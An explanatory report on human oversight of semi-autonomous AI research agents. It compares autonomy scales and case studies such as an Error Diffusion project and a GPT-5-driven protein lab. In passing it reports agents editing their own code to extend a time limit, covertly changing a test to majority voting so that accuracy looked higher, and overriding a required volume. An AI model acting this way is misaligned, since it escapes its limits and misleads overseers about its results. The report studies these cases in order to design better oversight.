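# Human Oversight of Semi-Autonomous AI Research Agents: How Little Is Justified, and How It Is Done

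## What AI research agents do and what oversight of them consists of

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project by itself, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory instruments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Many work in machine learning, where the whole experiment is a program, and others direct robots in chemistry and biology. Human oversight means a person follows what the agent does and can step in. In the lightest form, minimal oversight, a person sets the goal and reads the final result but approves nothing in between.

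### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that a chat model's information is limited to what people had written before its training ended, and that it cannot run software or act on data. An agent is such a model plus an ordinary program that sends it a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with a plan and a request, such as to run a script. The program runs the script and adds the output, including any error messages, to the model's next input. The model then revises the plan and makes another request, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

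No step in this cycle requires a person. People take part only where the builders have added an approval point, at which the agent must stop and wait for a person's decision.

The simplest AI research agent is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), the agent proposes a change to a program, trains the program briefly, and keeps the change only if a score improves. The paper notes that the score doesn't determine which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look. Without outside direction, the agent tends to settle into small refinements of whatever already works best.

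### One project, stage by stage

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides a machine-learning project into seven steps, from the first idea to the report. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project from start to publication, including who decided what along the way. Researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used their system, also called The Agentic Scientist, to extend Error Diffusion, an old method of training neural networks. Standard training passes error signals backwards through the network layer by layer (backpropagation). Error Diffusion instead broadcasts one error signal to all units, which is closer to what a brain might do.

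People chose the research question, the method and the benchmarks, and wrote rubrics setting out the conditions a valid result had to meet. The project was meant to avoid backpropagation, so one rubric forbade the system from covertly reintroducing it. Without that rubric, a high score could have come from backpropagation.

At the literature stage, someone must decide which earlier work matters and whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. The Agentic Scientist has a dedicated literature search only for writing the paper. The researchers checked every reference by hand, removed several that did not support their claims, and added the original Error Diffusion work, which survives only on an archived web page.

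Earlier versions of Error Diffusion could sort things into only two classes, and the system hypothesized that a new rule for routing errors would let the method handle more than two. It then wrote the code and ran the experiments, making many smaller decisions about what to try next, which failures to investigate and which variants to keep. Accuracy reached 96.7% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The researchers then moved the best version to a new kind of problem, learning by trial and error in simulated environments, and added a rubric for it.

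Analysis means choosing comparisons and deciding which conclusions the results justify. The system removed components one at a time and found that different ones mattered on different datasets. The researchers added statistical tests, which led them to change the draft's claim that the new method "significantly" exceeded the standard one to say that it was "on par". Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7% of the draft. These percentages are a poor measure of how much the checking mattered, since the change to "on par" took only a few words but removed a finding. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk.

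This was a good deal more than minimal oversight. People held both ends of the project and also changed its course in the middle.

### What an error can touch

In computer-only work, an error affects only files at first. If the operators keep saved states (copies of the code, data and notes at one moment), they can return to the one before the mistake and lose only computing time. The error becomes serious once someone publishes it or builds on it. Some computer-only work is also easy to check. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that verifying a candidate solution in mathematics and program search takes almost no resources, while each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

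Physical experiments cannot be undone, because restoring a saved state does not bring back a used-up sample. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a false sentence is undesirable, but that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

In studies with human participants, an error can harm a person, for example through a wrong dose or a leaked medical record. Ethics committees normally review such studies before they begin. There is little evidence on research agents in this setting. Lange and colleagues tested their system only on computational machine learning, and they state that the results do not show that it would transfer to physical experiments or human-subject studies.

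The equipment is an unreliable guide to which setting a project belongs in. An agent that analyses patient records on a laptop does nothing physical, but it can harm the patients if it mishandles their data.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They wrote with high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis in mind, but their conditions for effective oversight apply to research with little adjustment. Overseers need information, time, competence and the power to stop or reverse what the system does.

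The overseer needs access to the signs of trouble, which for a research agent usually means the code, logs and raw data as well as the finished paper. They need time to read this material, and enough time to act between the first sign and the damage. A warning that arrives after a robot has moved is too late. They also need to know the specific subject. To notice that a program has indirectly reintroduced backpropagation, for example, they must know what that would look like in code. Finally, they need permission to intervene and a workable way of doing so. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

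*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that human oversight is effective only if the overseer has causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The last condition means that the overseer must want to do the job. This is difficult in research because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, the person using an agent is often also its overseer. A scientist who has waited a week for a result has reasons to want it to be right.

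### Before, during and after the work

Oversight can happen before, during or after the agent's work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call these anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous oversight. Before the work, a person limits what the agent may do through its permissions, its budget or rubrics like those in the Error Diffusion project. During the work, a person watches and can intervene immediately. Afterwards, a person reviews the logs and results, when it is too late to stop decisions already in effect but the next run can still be changed.

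Oversight before a run can have more influence than it appears to. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which an agent chose a question, did the study on a laptop and revised the paper, all with no research input from people. In 13 earlier development runs, the agent's developers changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, and these changes coincided with large shifts in the papers' topics. Whoever chose the final wording had therefore already done much to steer the five reported runs.

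Three common phrases describe how a person is involved in a process. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its output without them, as when an agent waits for approval. Baum and Laux compare this position to a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it, as when an agent allows a minute for a veto and then proceeds. This position is more like a switch. "Out of the loop" ordinarily means that nobody has either role.

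Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" apply to particular decisions, so more than one can apply within a project. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm a lane change but makes an emergency stop by itself. Under minimal oversight, a researcher who must consent before the final report goes out is in the loop for its release but out of the loop for every choice that led to it. A researcher who signs off without reading the report is still in the loop, but is not providing human oversight as Baum and Laux use the term, which requires being prepared and able to intervene effectively.

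### From Adam to The AI Scientist

Machines ran experiments well before language models could help. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. His own robot scientist Adam, which he and his colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, studied the genes of baker's yeast. It represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor Eve (2015) screened compounds for new drugs and used each round of results to choose the next. King traces the autonomous laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, back to Eve. Both machines worked in a narrow space that their designers had defined in advance, and much of the oversight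 consisted of setting those limits.

Language models widened the range of tasks a research agent could attempt. In 2023, Coscientist combined them with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to perform chemistry tasks, and ChemCrow connected one to specialist chemical software. In 2024, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist developed ideas, wrote code and manuscripts, and simulated peer review. At times it edited its own code to extend its time limit. Its creators recommended treating its results as hints that deserved a follow-up study, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In 2025, a second version produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, and the system's makers then withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand. Such an agent can attempt anything it can write as a program, so its designers can't list its possible mistakes in advance, as Adam's designers could.

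### Two systems of autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an updated Eve, which Wik (2026) describes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* as a closed-loop AI laboratory for yeast research. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) explains how software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, linked the patterns to measurements of amino acids inside cells, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. One hypothesis connected low levels of the amino acid arginine with resistance to caffeine. If that is right, extra arginine should make caffeine more harmful.

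A language-model agent wrote several versions of an explanation and a test plan, and a second agent picked the best. A person then checked the plan for safety. A third agent translated it into a machine-readable protocol and could retry up to three times if the protocol failed validation. Robots prepared the plates, grew the yeast for 20 hours and processed the samples for chemical analysis. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%. Each added millimole of arginine per litre cut growth by 19.0% beyond the separate effects of the two substances, and a control with another amino acid had a weaker effect. Other predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast against lithium, and lysine raised tolerance to concentrated sugar instead of lowering it.

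The word "autonomously" in the headline needs some qualification. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the workflow "is not fully automated", although it needs no intellectual input from people once they have defined its scope and limits. Staff mixed stock solutions, moved some plates by hand, carried files between machines that had no network connection, and reviewed every plan for safety. Each of these tasks put a person in the loop, since the experiment would stop if nobody did it, but only the safety review was oversight. It was an approval point in the full sense, and the last step before a plan started on its way to the robots. Brunnsåker and colleagues think software could take over this review too, but they describe that as active research.

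The Agentic Scientist, from October 2026, works only on computers and can run with a researcher or alone. Either way, it starts with a program to improve and another that scores the attempts. Several agents then search for improvements in parallel. In each cycle, one agent, which may read but not run experiments, commits to a hypothesis, a plan and rubrics. Another writes the code and tests it within a fixed budget. A new program replaces the current best only if it is correct and scores higher. Further agents run comparisons and write the paper. An audit agent, which is a separate AI system, checks claims against the record of the work to find numbers and conclusions that the data do not support.

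In one run without a researcher, the system worked on a method for storing long documents in small add-ons to a language model. The method makes one add-on for each part of the document, and facts from different parts got mixed up. Over 40 cycles, the system found that redesigning the network hardly helped, but that choosing the add-on according to the question did help. On an artificial retrieval task, accuracy rose from at most 51.7% without this change to 98.0% with it and two smaller changes. The system also wrote the paper.

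Other systems from the same months offer similar modes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) lets a scientist edit and select hypotheses or leaves the selection to the system, and *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from an expert and runs the whole cycle without human intervention. Evidence for the quality of work done without human involvement still comes largely from automatic scores and AI reviewers. Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects across five tasks and graded the papers with an AI reviewer, whose scores they treat as a proxy for perceived quality, not as proof of correctness. Only the Error Diffusion paper, with all its human corrections, went to outside reviewers. Lange and colleagues see the two modes as complementary, with autonomous runs cheaply screening many directions and people turning the best ones into verified results.

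That verification has to catch cases like one in their tests, where the agent was asked to improve the training of a language model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one configuration, the agent also changed how the model was tested, letting it answer several times and submit the majority answer where the original allowed a single try. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. No rubric had forbidden the change, and neither the scoring program nor the rubric checks flagged it. The researchers found it afterwards, when they audited the programs by hand.

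## Describing how much an agent does without a person

Published descriptions often disagree about how independently the same agent works. For example, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) puts The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system, at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (Takahashi) puts it at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, but only within the narrow field of improving well-defined scores in computer experiments.

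An autonomy level is a position on a scale that describes which decisions the agent makes and which a person makes. Each scale covers different decisions, so a level's number means very little without the name of its scale.

### What each scale measures

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers design it to operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the user's role. Their example is a request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

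- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as suggested search terms.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and the findings but leaves the work to the agent.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
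- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

Minimal oversight comes close to level 5, although a person who reads the final result can still refuse to use it.

This scale fits any kind of agent. King's scale is for science and has six levels, based on how much people intervene in the research. At level 0, AI is an ordinary tool, and at level 1 it does one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. A level 2 system joins several tasks together, but people still select, approve and carry information between them. A level 3 system chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, but people fix the question and the range of experiments. A level 4 system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, while people set the goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. A level 5 system finds important problems and invents new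 methods, with no human intervention in the discovery process.

Takahashi defines levels of autonomy by what people must supply before the system can start. At level 0 they supply a complete program. At level 1 they supply a set of possible answers and a way of scoring them, and the system searches by calculation alone, as a program that plays the board game Go does. Level 2 needs the same inputs, but only a real experiment can produce the score. At level 3 the system generates hypotheses in a format that people chose, such as equations, and at level 4 it chooses the format too. At level 5 it needs only a research goal, and at level 6 it sets the goal itself. Takahashi places testing any hypothesis a person might supply at level 5, above generating hypotheses, because the system must first understand what an unrestricted hypothesis means.

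*AutoResearch AI* defines five levels of autonomy, based mainly on who verifies the work. At level 0 people do everything, and at level 1 AI helps with searching and drafting. At level 2 AI carries out substantial work, but people judge whether the results are valid. At level 3 AI leads and people handle exceptions, and at level 4 routine research no longer needs people. The survey applies these levels to five stages of research: reading the literature, forming hypotheses and plans, experimenting, validating, and reporting. It also splits level 2 into single-step execution, interactive work and whole pipelines, because most current systems that carry out research are at that level. Even a pipeline that runs from an idea to a finished paper stays at level 2 as long as someone has to check its results routinely.

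That helps explain the first two labels for The AI Scientist. *AutoResearch AI* gives each system the lowest level consistent with what it has demonstrated. Ding and colleagues record the highest level each system reached, and their level 4 requires only that results feed back into the next step.

The sixth scale, set out in *What is an autonomous lab?*, comes from Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that builds and sells automated laboratories. It has six levels. Scientists work by hand at level 0. They program robots for a single protocol at level 1 and for tens of protocols at once at level 2. At level 3 they plan an experiment and submit it in ordinary language. At level 4 they give only a research direction, and an AI agent plans the experiments and sends them to the laboratory. People do the same at level 5, but the laboratory can run most experiments in a whole field, which the company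 estimates takes more than 100 pieces of equipment. A customer could therefore move from level 4 to level 5 by buying more instruments, without changing what people decide.

### Why one label hides so much

Ding and colleagues get their levels from five separate questions, which they call axes.

- Initiative: who selects the problem or the next action?
- Judgment: who decides whether an idea is new, a result valid and the evidence sufficient?
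- Execution: does the system run tools and experiments without approval at each step?
- Iteration: does it revise its hypotheses in response to results?
- Accountability: have the developers disclosed the logs, prompts, random seeds and human interventions?

An agent can score high on some of these and low on others. It might run thousands of experiments without approval and adjust its plan after each batch, while people choose the problem and decide which findings are real. A single level combines the agent's work with the work people kept, and the latter is usually harder to check. Accountability is a different kind of measure, since publishing a log does not make an agent more independent. It is on the list because, without disclosure, readers have only the developers' word for the other four answers.

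Ding and colleagues coded 24 working systems and found nine whose results feed into the next step. All nine have the same headline level on the iteration axis, but their feedback differs. In seven, it was internal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's grade, and a system that optimizes its own score can run for a long time without producing a true finding. For an eighth, the released material did not show the feedback that its makers described. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that does not use a language model, used an outside measurement to choose the next experiment.

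To check whether people apply these labels consistently, a second coder labelled ten of the systems without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on the autonomy level in only 50% of cases, but on which materials the developers had released in 90%. The comparison is rough because the second coder read only abstracts, while the first read full papers. Still, people plausibly agree more easily on whether code is public than on whether a system "chains multiple stages".

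The description should instead report facts of that simpler kind. For each stage, it should name the decisions that mattered, who or what made each one, and whether the work would have continued if no person had acted. It should also count the human interventions, including those between runs. Anyone with the same records could then check every entry and assign a level of autonomy on any scale they chose.

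### Autonomy, capability and risk

King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He points out that important discoveries can come from a system at level 3, and that one at level 5 can turn out work that is unimportant or mistaken. Takahashi's scale puts AlphaGo at level 1, even though it beat one of the best human Go players, because people gave it the rules and the game never leaves the computer. But he would count an artificial cell with very simple information processing as level 6, in a broad sense, if it worked out for itself how to respond to its surroundings.

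Confusing autonomy with reliability is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer. A high level of autonomy means that an error can carry through many steps before a person sees it, but the level doesn't indicate how often errors occur or how much harm they can do. The potential harm depends on the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues call the capacity to act "agency", as distinct from autonomy. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has less agency than one that can browse, write files and send messages but stops to ask before each step.

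They also argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer could build the example agent at any of the five levels with the same model, tools and computer, and could require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Existing software supports this, since AutoResearchClaw, an open-source research pipeline, offers seven modes of human intervention. So a model being good enough to work alone is not a sufficient reason for letting it do so, and whoever chose the setting can be asked to explain the choice.

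However, an agent's autonomy level also depends on how well its limits are enforced. An agent that can rewrite its own limits, as The AI Scientist did with its time limit, does not have the autonomy level its designers intended.

The way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy also depends on the agent's capability. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. The same agent would get a lower level on harder tasks, even if its design stayed the same. The test is useful, but it measures the least supervision an agent needs for a certain kind of work. That result should be listed separately, next to the supervision the agent actually had.

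### A worked example: GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced "an AI-driven autonomous lab", built with Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in enough detail to code it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. All are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the project.

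Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the fluid that contains the protein-making machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the desired protein along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The yield depends on the mixture, and there are far too many possible mixtures to try by hand. The goal here was to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield directly.

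In each cycle, GPT-5 designed a plastic plate with 384 small wells, holding 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. A program then checked against a fixed template that the plate could be run, with the right layout, ingredients in stock and volumes within limits. This check could not establish whether the plate was worth running. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Other software turned the accepted designs into robot instructions. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow, and the results went back to GPT-5.

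| Stage | GPT-5 | Software and robots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No part | No part | Chose the protein, the goal and the limits of the search |
| Hypotheses | Interpreted trends and suggested more than 20 new ingredients | No part | Asked for a ranking and bought what was on sale |
| Design | Chose the mixtures | Rejected invalid plates | Wrote the template and set the method for choosing among valid designs |
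| Execution | No part | Mixed, incubated and measured | Wrote every robot protocol, prepared the materials, loaded and unloaded them |
| Analysis | Read the results and planned the next plates | Calculated yields and returned them | Changed materials, data and tools between rounds |
| Confirmation | Summarised findings when prompted | Retested good mixtures in larger wells | Retested them by hand in tubes, checked the summary and wrote the paper |

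Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That is accurate for a single cycle, but people did much more between the six rounds. In the first round, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 criticised in its notes. Staff reformulated several stock solutions and tested them by hand, and the typical variation fell to 17%. After the third round, they changed the DNA and improved the lysate. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more detailed measurements and a paper describing the best earlier recipe. Cost and yield then improved sharply. Because these changes came so close together, we cannot tell from this run how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from better materials.

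The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the earlier recipe's $698, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39. These cost and yield figures come from the small tubes that staff tested by hand, because mixtures generally yield more there than in the robots' plates. Some of the saving came from amounts that GPT-5 did not vary. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. The robots added the same dose of each to every reaction, using 25% lysate by volume instead of 30% and a little over half the earlier recipe's concentration of DNA.

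Even the number of experiments is hard to state exactly. The headline figure of 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates covers the whole project. The six rounds used 480 plates and, according to Smith and colleagues, 29,527 different mixtures, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. They give the duration as six months, including two for the last three rounds. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months for all 36,000 mixtures.

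Two of the 480 plates had serious design faults that passed the automatic check. On one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well held only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. On the other, it tried to override the required amount of a buffer solution to make room for more ingredients, which pushed the total volume over the limit. This second fault is probably the one Scientific American describes, in which GPT-5 set a negative volume of water and technicians noticed but ran the plate anyway. If so, people approved a plate during the supposedly automatic part of the process. Smith and colleagues mention only that they found the fault and tightened the template.

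### The same run on six scales

Applying each scale's definitions to these facts gives the following labels.

| Scale | Label | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 4 within a round, 2 for the project | People dealt only with supplies and obstacles during a round, but shared the work over the project |
| King (0–5) | 3 within a round, 2 for the project | GPT-5 chose experiments inside fixed limits, and people moved the limits between rounds |
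| *AutoResearch AI* (0–4) | 2 | People verified the results |
| Takahashi (0–6) | 2 | People supplied the ingredients and the goal, and only experiments could give the score |
| Ginkgo Bioworks (0–5) | 4 | People set a direction, and GPT-5 planned the experiments |
| Ding and colleagues (0–5) | 4 | Physical measurements shaped the next designs |

Some of these levels are open to dispute. GPT-5 wrote its hypotheses in free text, and Takahashi gave The AI Scientist level 4 partly for doing the same, so a generous coder could argue for more than level 2. But the search was still an optimisation over ingredients that people had made available, which is Takahashi's description of level 2. Ginkgo's own scale requires a level 4 agent to be able to analyse the scientific literature, which GPT-5 could not access for the first three rounds, so a strict coder would give level 4 only to the second half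 of the run.

The stage-by-stage table is less open to dispute and better for checking what others write about the run. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that GPT-5 "designed, executed, analyzed and iteratively refined" 36,000 experiments with minimal human intervention. The claim that GPT-5 designed the experiments holds up well, but robots executed them, using protocols that staff had written. Human intervention was minimal only within a round. Readers can use the questions below to check any claim of full autonomy in the same way.

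| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Which scale does the label come from, and which stages does it cover? | A definition for the level, and any stage the claim leaves out |
| Who chose the problem and the measure of success? | Earlier trial runs in which people adjusted the goal or the instructions |
| What did people change between runs? | New materials, data, tools, prompts or rules |
| What had people fixed in advance? | Templates, protocols and allowed actions that did part of the work |
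| Who decided that the result was right? | A measurement or test from outside the system, or only its own score |
| How many attempts were there, and who picked the one to report? | Failed and abandoned runs as well as the best one |
| Can an outsider check the answers? | Logs that include the human interventions |

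## Deciding whether a project can run with little supervision

An autonomy level describes how much people supervised an agent, which may differ from how much they should have. Those who favour minimal oversight usually argue that waiting for people is slow, that agents now make better choices than experts, that human reviewers do the job badly, or that a good verifier (an automatic test of whether a result is right) makes watching the process unnecessary. Each argument holds for some projects but not others, depending mostly on how easily someone can discover a mistake and whether they can undo it.

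### The cost of waiting

An agent that waits for people loses most of its speed. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that took psychology studies from hypothesis to manuscript in an average of 17 hours of processing, at about $114 per study, excluding participant payments. If such a system stopped for approval four times and each reviewer took a day to answer, a study would take almost five days, and the system would be idle for 85% of that time.

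Even Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who argue for much more supervision in *Risks of AI scientists*, concede that more thorough safety checks slow a system down. They suggest sorting decisions by urgency. An action that fits an already validated template can go ahead at once, while a decision with long-term consequences gets a fuller assessment. A team can also let the agent work on another branch of the project while it waits for an answer.

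A more serious objection is that a faster agent doesn't necessarily produce findings faster. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much it has been checked. Its example is a laboratory that can properly test five candidates while an agent proposes five hundred. Removing an approval point there would only lengthen the queue for testing. The speed argument is strongest when the agent can also run the decisive test at its own pace.

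### Who chooses the better experiment

If agents choose experiments better than their supervisors do, an approval point could make the research worse. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as selecting training data for a language model. To measure judgement separately from programming skill, *TasteVal* had the person or model under test only describe each experiment in words. The same coding agent wrote and ran every program and reported the results. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

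At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the human standard for that problem. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each of 20 models made six attempts per problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by its compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result, ignoring the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

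These problems suit minimal oversight unusually well because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the agent sees a score for each submission. On four of the problems, they also withheld the scores and the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the scores. Still, losing the score could plausibly halve the multiplier, and most research has no such score.

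The models were also unoriginal. None of 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so this is a weak reason to put a person in charge. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component.

People and models also read their results differently, and this difference matters more for oversight. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck. A supervisor who can't choose a better next experiment than the agent may still be the right person to decide whether the agent's result is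 real.

People had also chosen the problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make that kind of choice by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to check.

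Agents also struggle with much ordinary scientific work. Terminal-Bench, a project that tests agents on practical computer tasks, assembled 70 workflows from research in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, completed 30% of them.

These results are compatible with TasteVal, where people set the goal and supplied a measure of progress, and a separate agent did the programming. A team can reasonably let an agent choose its own experiments when people have set the goal and can measure progress towards it. There is much less evidence for letting the agent choose the goal or judge how important its findings are.

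### Automatic checks in place of people

A supporter of minimal oversight can accept all this and still doubt that a person would supervise well. Reviewers have other work and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wehr and colleagues point out that researchers typically read 200 to 300 articles a year, while many fields publish thousands. A reviewer may not know about the earlier study that undermines the new one.

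Wehr and colleagues' system includes agents that review the methods, analysis, figures and text. Other agents revise the work until it passes or they run out of attempts. To test how much this helps, Wehr and colleagues removed the reviewers from one of four stages at a time and ran a study three times for each stage. Of the 12 runs, three failed completely and another three failed partly, for example by leaving out sections or figures. When they removed the component that finds and stores relevant articles, the system invented an average of six references per paper, compared with none before. Software can check every time that all the references exist, a task that is tedious for a person.

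This is evidence that automatic review is better than no review, but Wehr and colleagues didn't compare it with review by a competent person. The numbers are also small, and Explore Science, the company that makes the system, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

Automatic reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the agent they review. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* distinguishes adding opinions from adding independent evidence. A second model that reads the same log adds a little evidence, while an agent that repeats the analysis from the raw data adds more. The Explore Science system uses models from five companies, which may help, but those models were probably trained on much of the same text. A copy of the research agent is a particularly poor reviewer because it has the same training and probably the same blind spots.

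A fixed rule doesn't have those blind spots, but it covers only what its writer thought of. That is why the agent that Lange and colleagues audited could raise its score by changing the test.

Wehr and colleagues, who built the automatic reviewers, also used human oversight when their study involved human participants. The software could have launched the study with a single command, but they chose to check the settings and launch it by hand, which kept an approval point before a step they couldn't undo. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout.

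### What a proof checker settles

The argument from verifiers, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether people or models review better. If a test accepts only correct results, it doesn't matter how the agent reached them. Mathematics comes closest to having such a test, and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is a good case for examining the argument.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables or their opposites, and at least one of the three must hold. The question is whether any of the 2ⁿ possible settings of the variables satisfies them all. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that no method can do fundamentally better than trying every setting. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, states the hypothesis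 formally as the claim that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

The hypothesis is false. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time is at most a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. But the fraction shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it falls to one half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, so nobody will solve practical problems faster this way. The result matters to theory because, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger one.

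According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the process. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar algorithm.

Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 700 hours to read. Nobody needs to read them all to check the proof, because Anthropic also released it in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms, so the model's false starts don't affect the check.

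But the kernel checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the one in the paper that people care about. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can confirm a proof but cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author meant. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example in which someone wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but writes a theorem that begins "if p is prime and p equals 4". No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion follows, including that p is odd. Lean accepts the proof, even though the theorem doesn't cover any of the primes greater than 2.

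For the 3-SAT result, Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, sets out what reviewers must establish about OpenAI's version, and most of it applies equally to Anthropic's:

- The formulas in the file must be ordinary 3-SAT formulas.
- The definitions of the machine and its running time must match what computer scientists mean by them.
- The proof must not depend on doubtful assumptions.

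Software can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person who knows the subject has to read the definitions.

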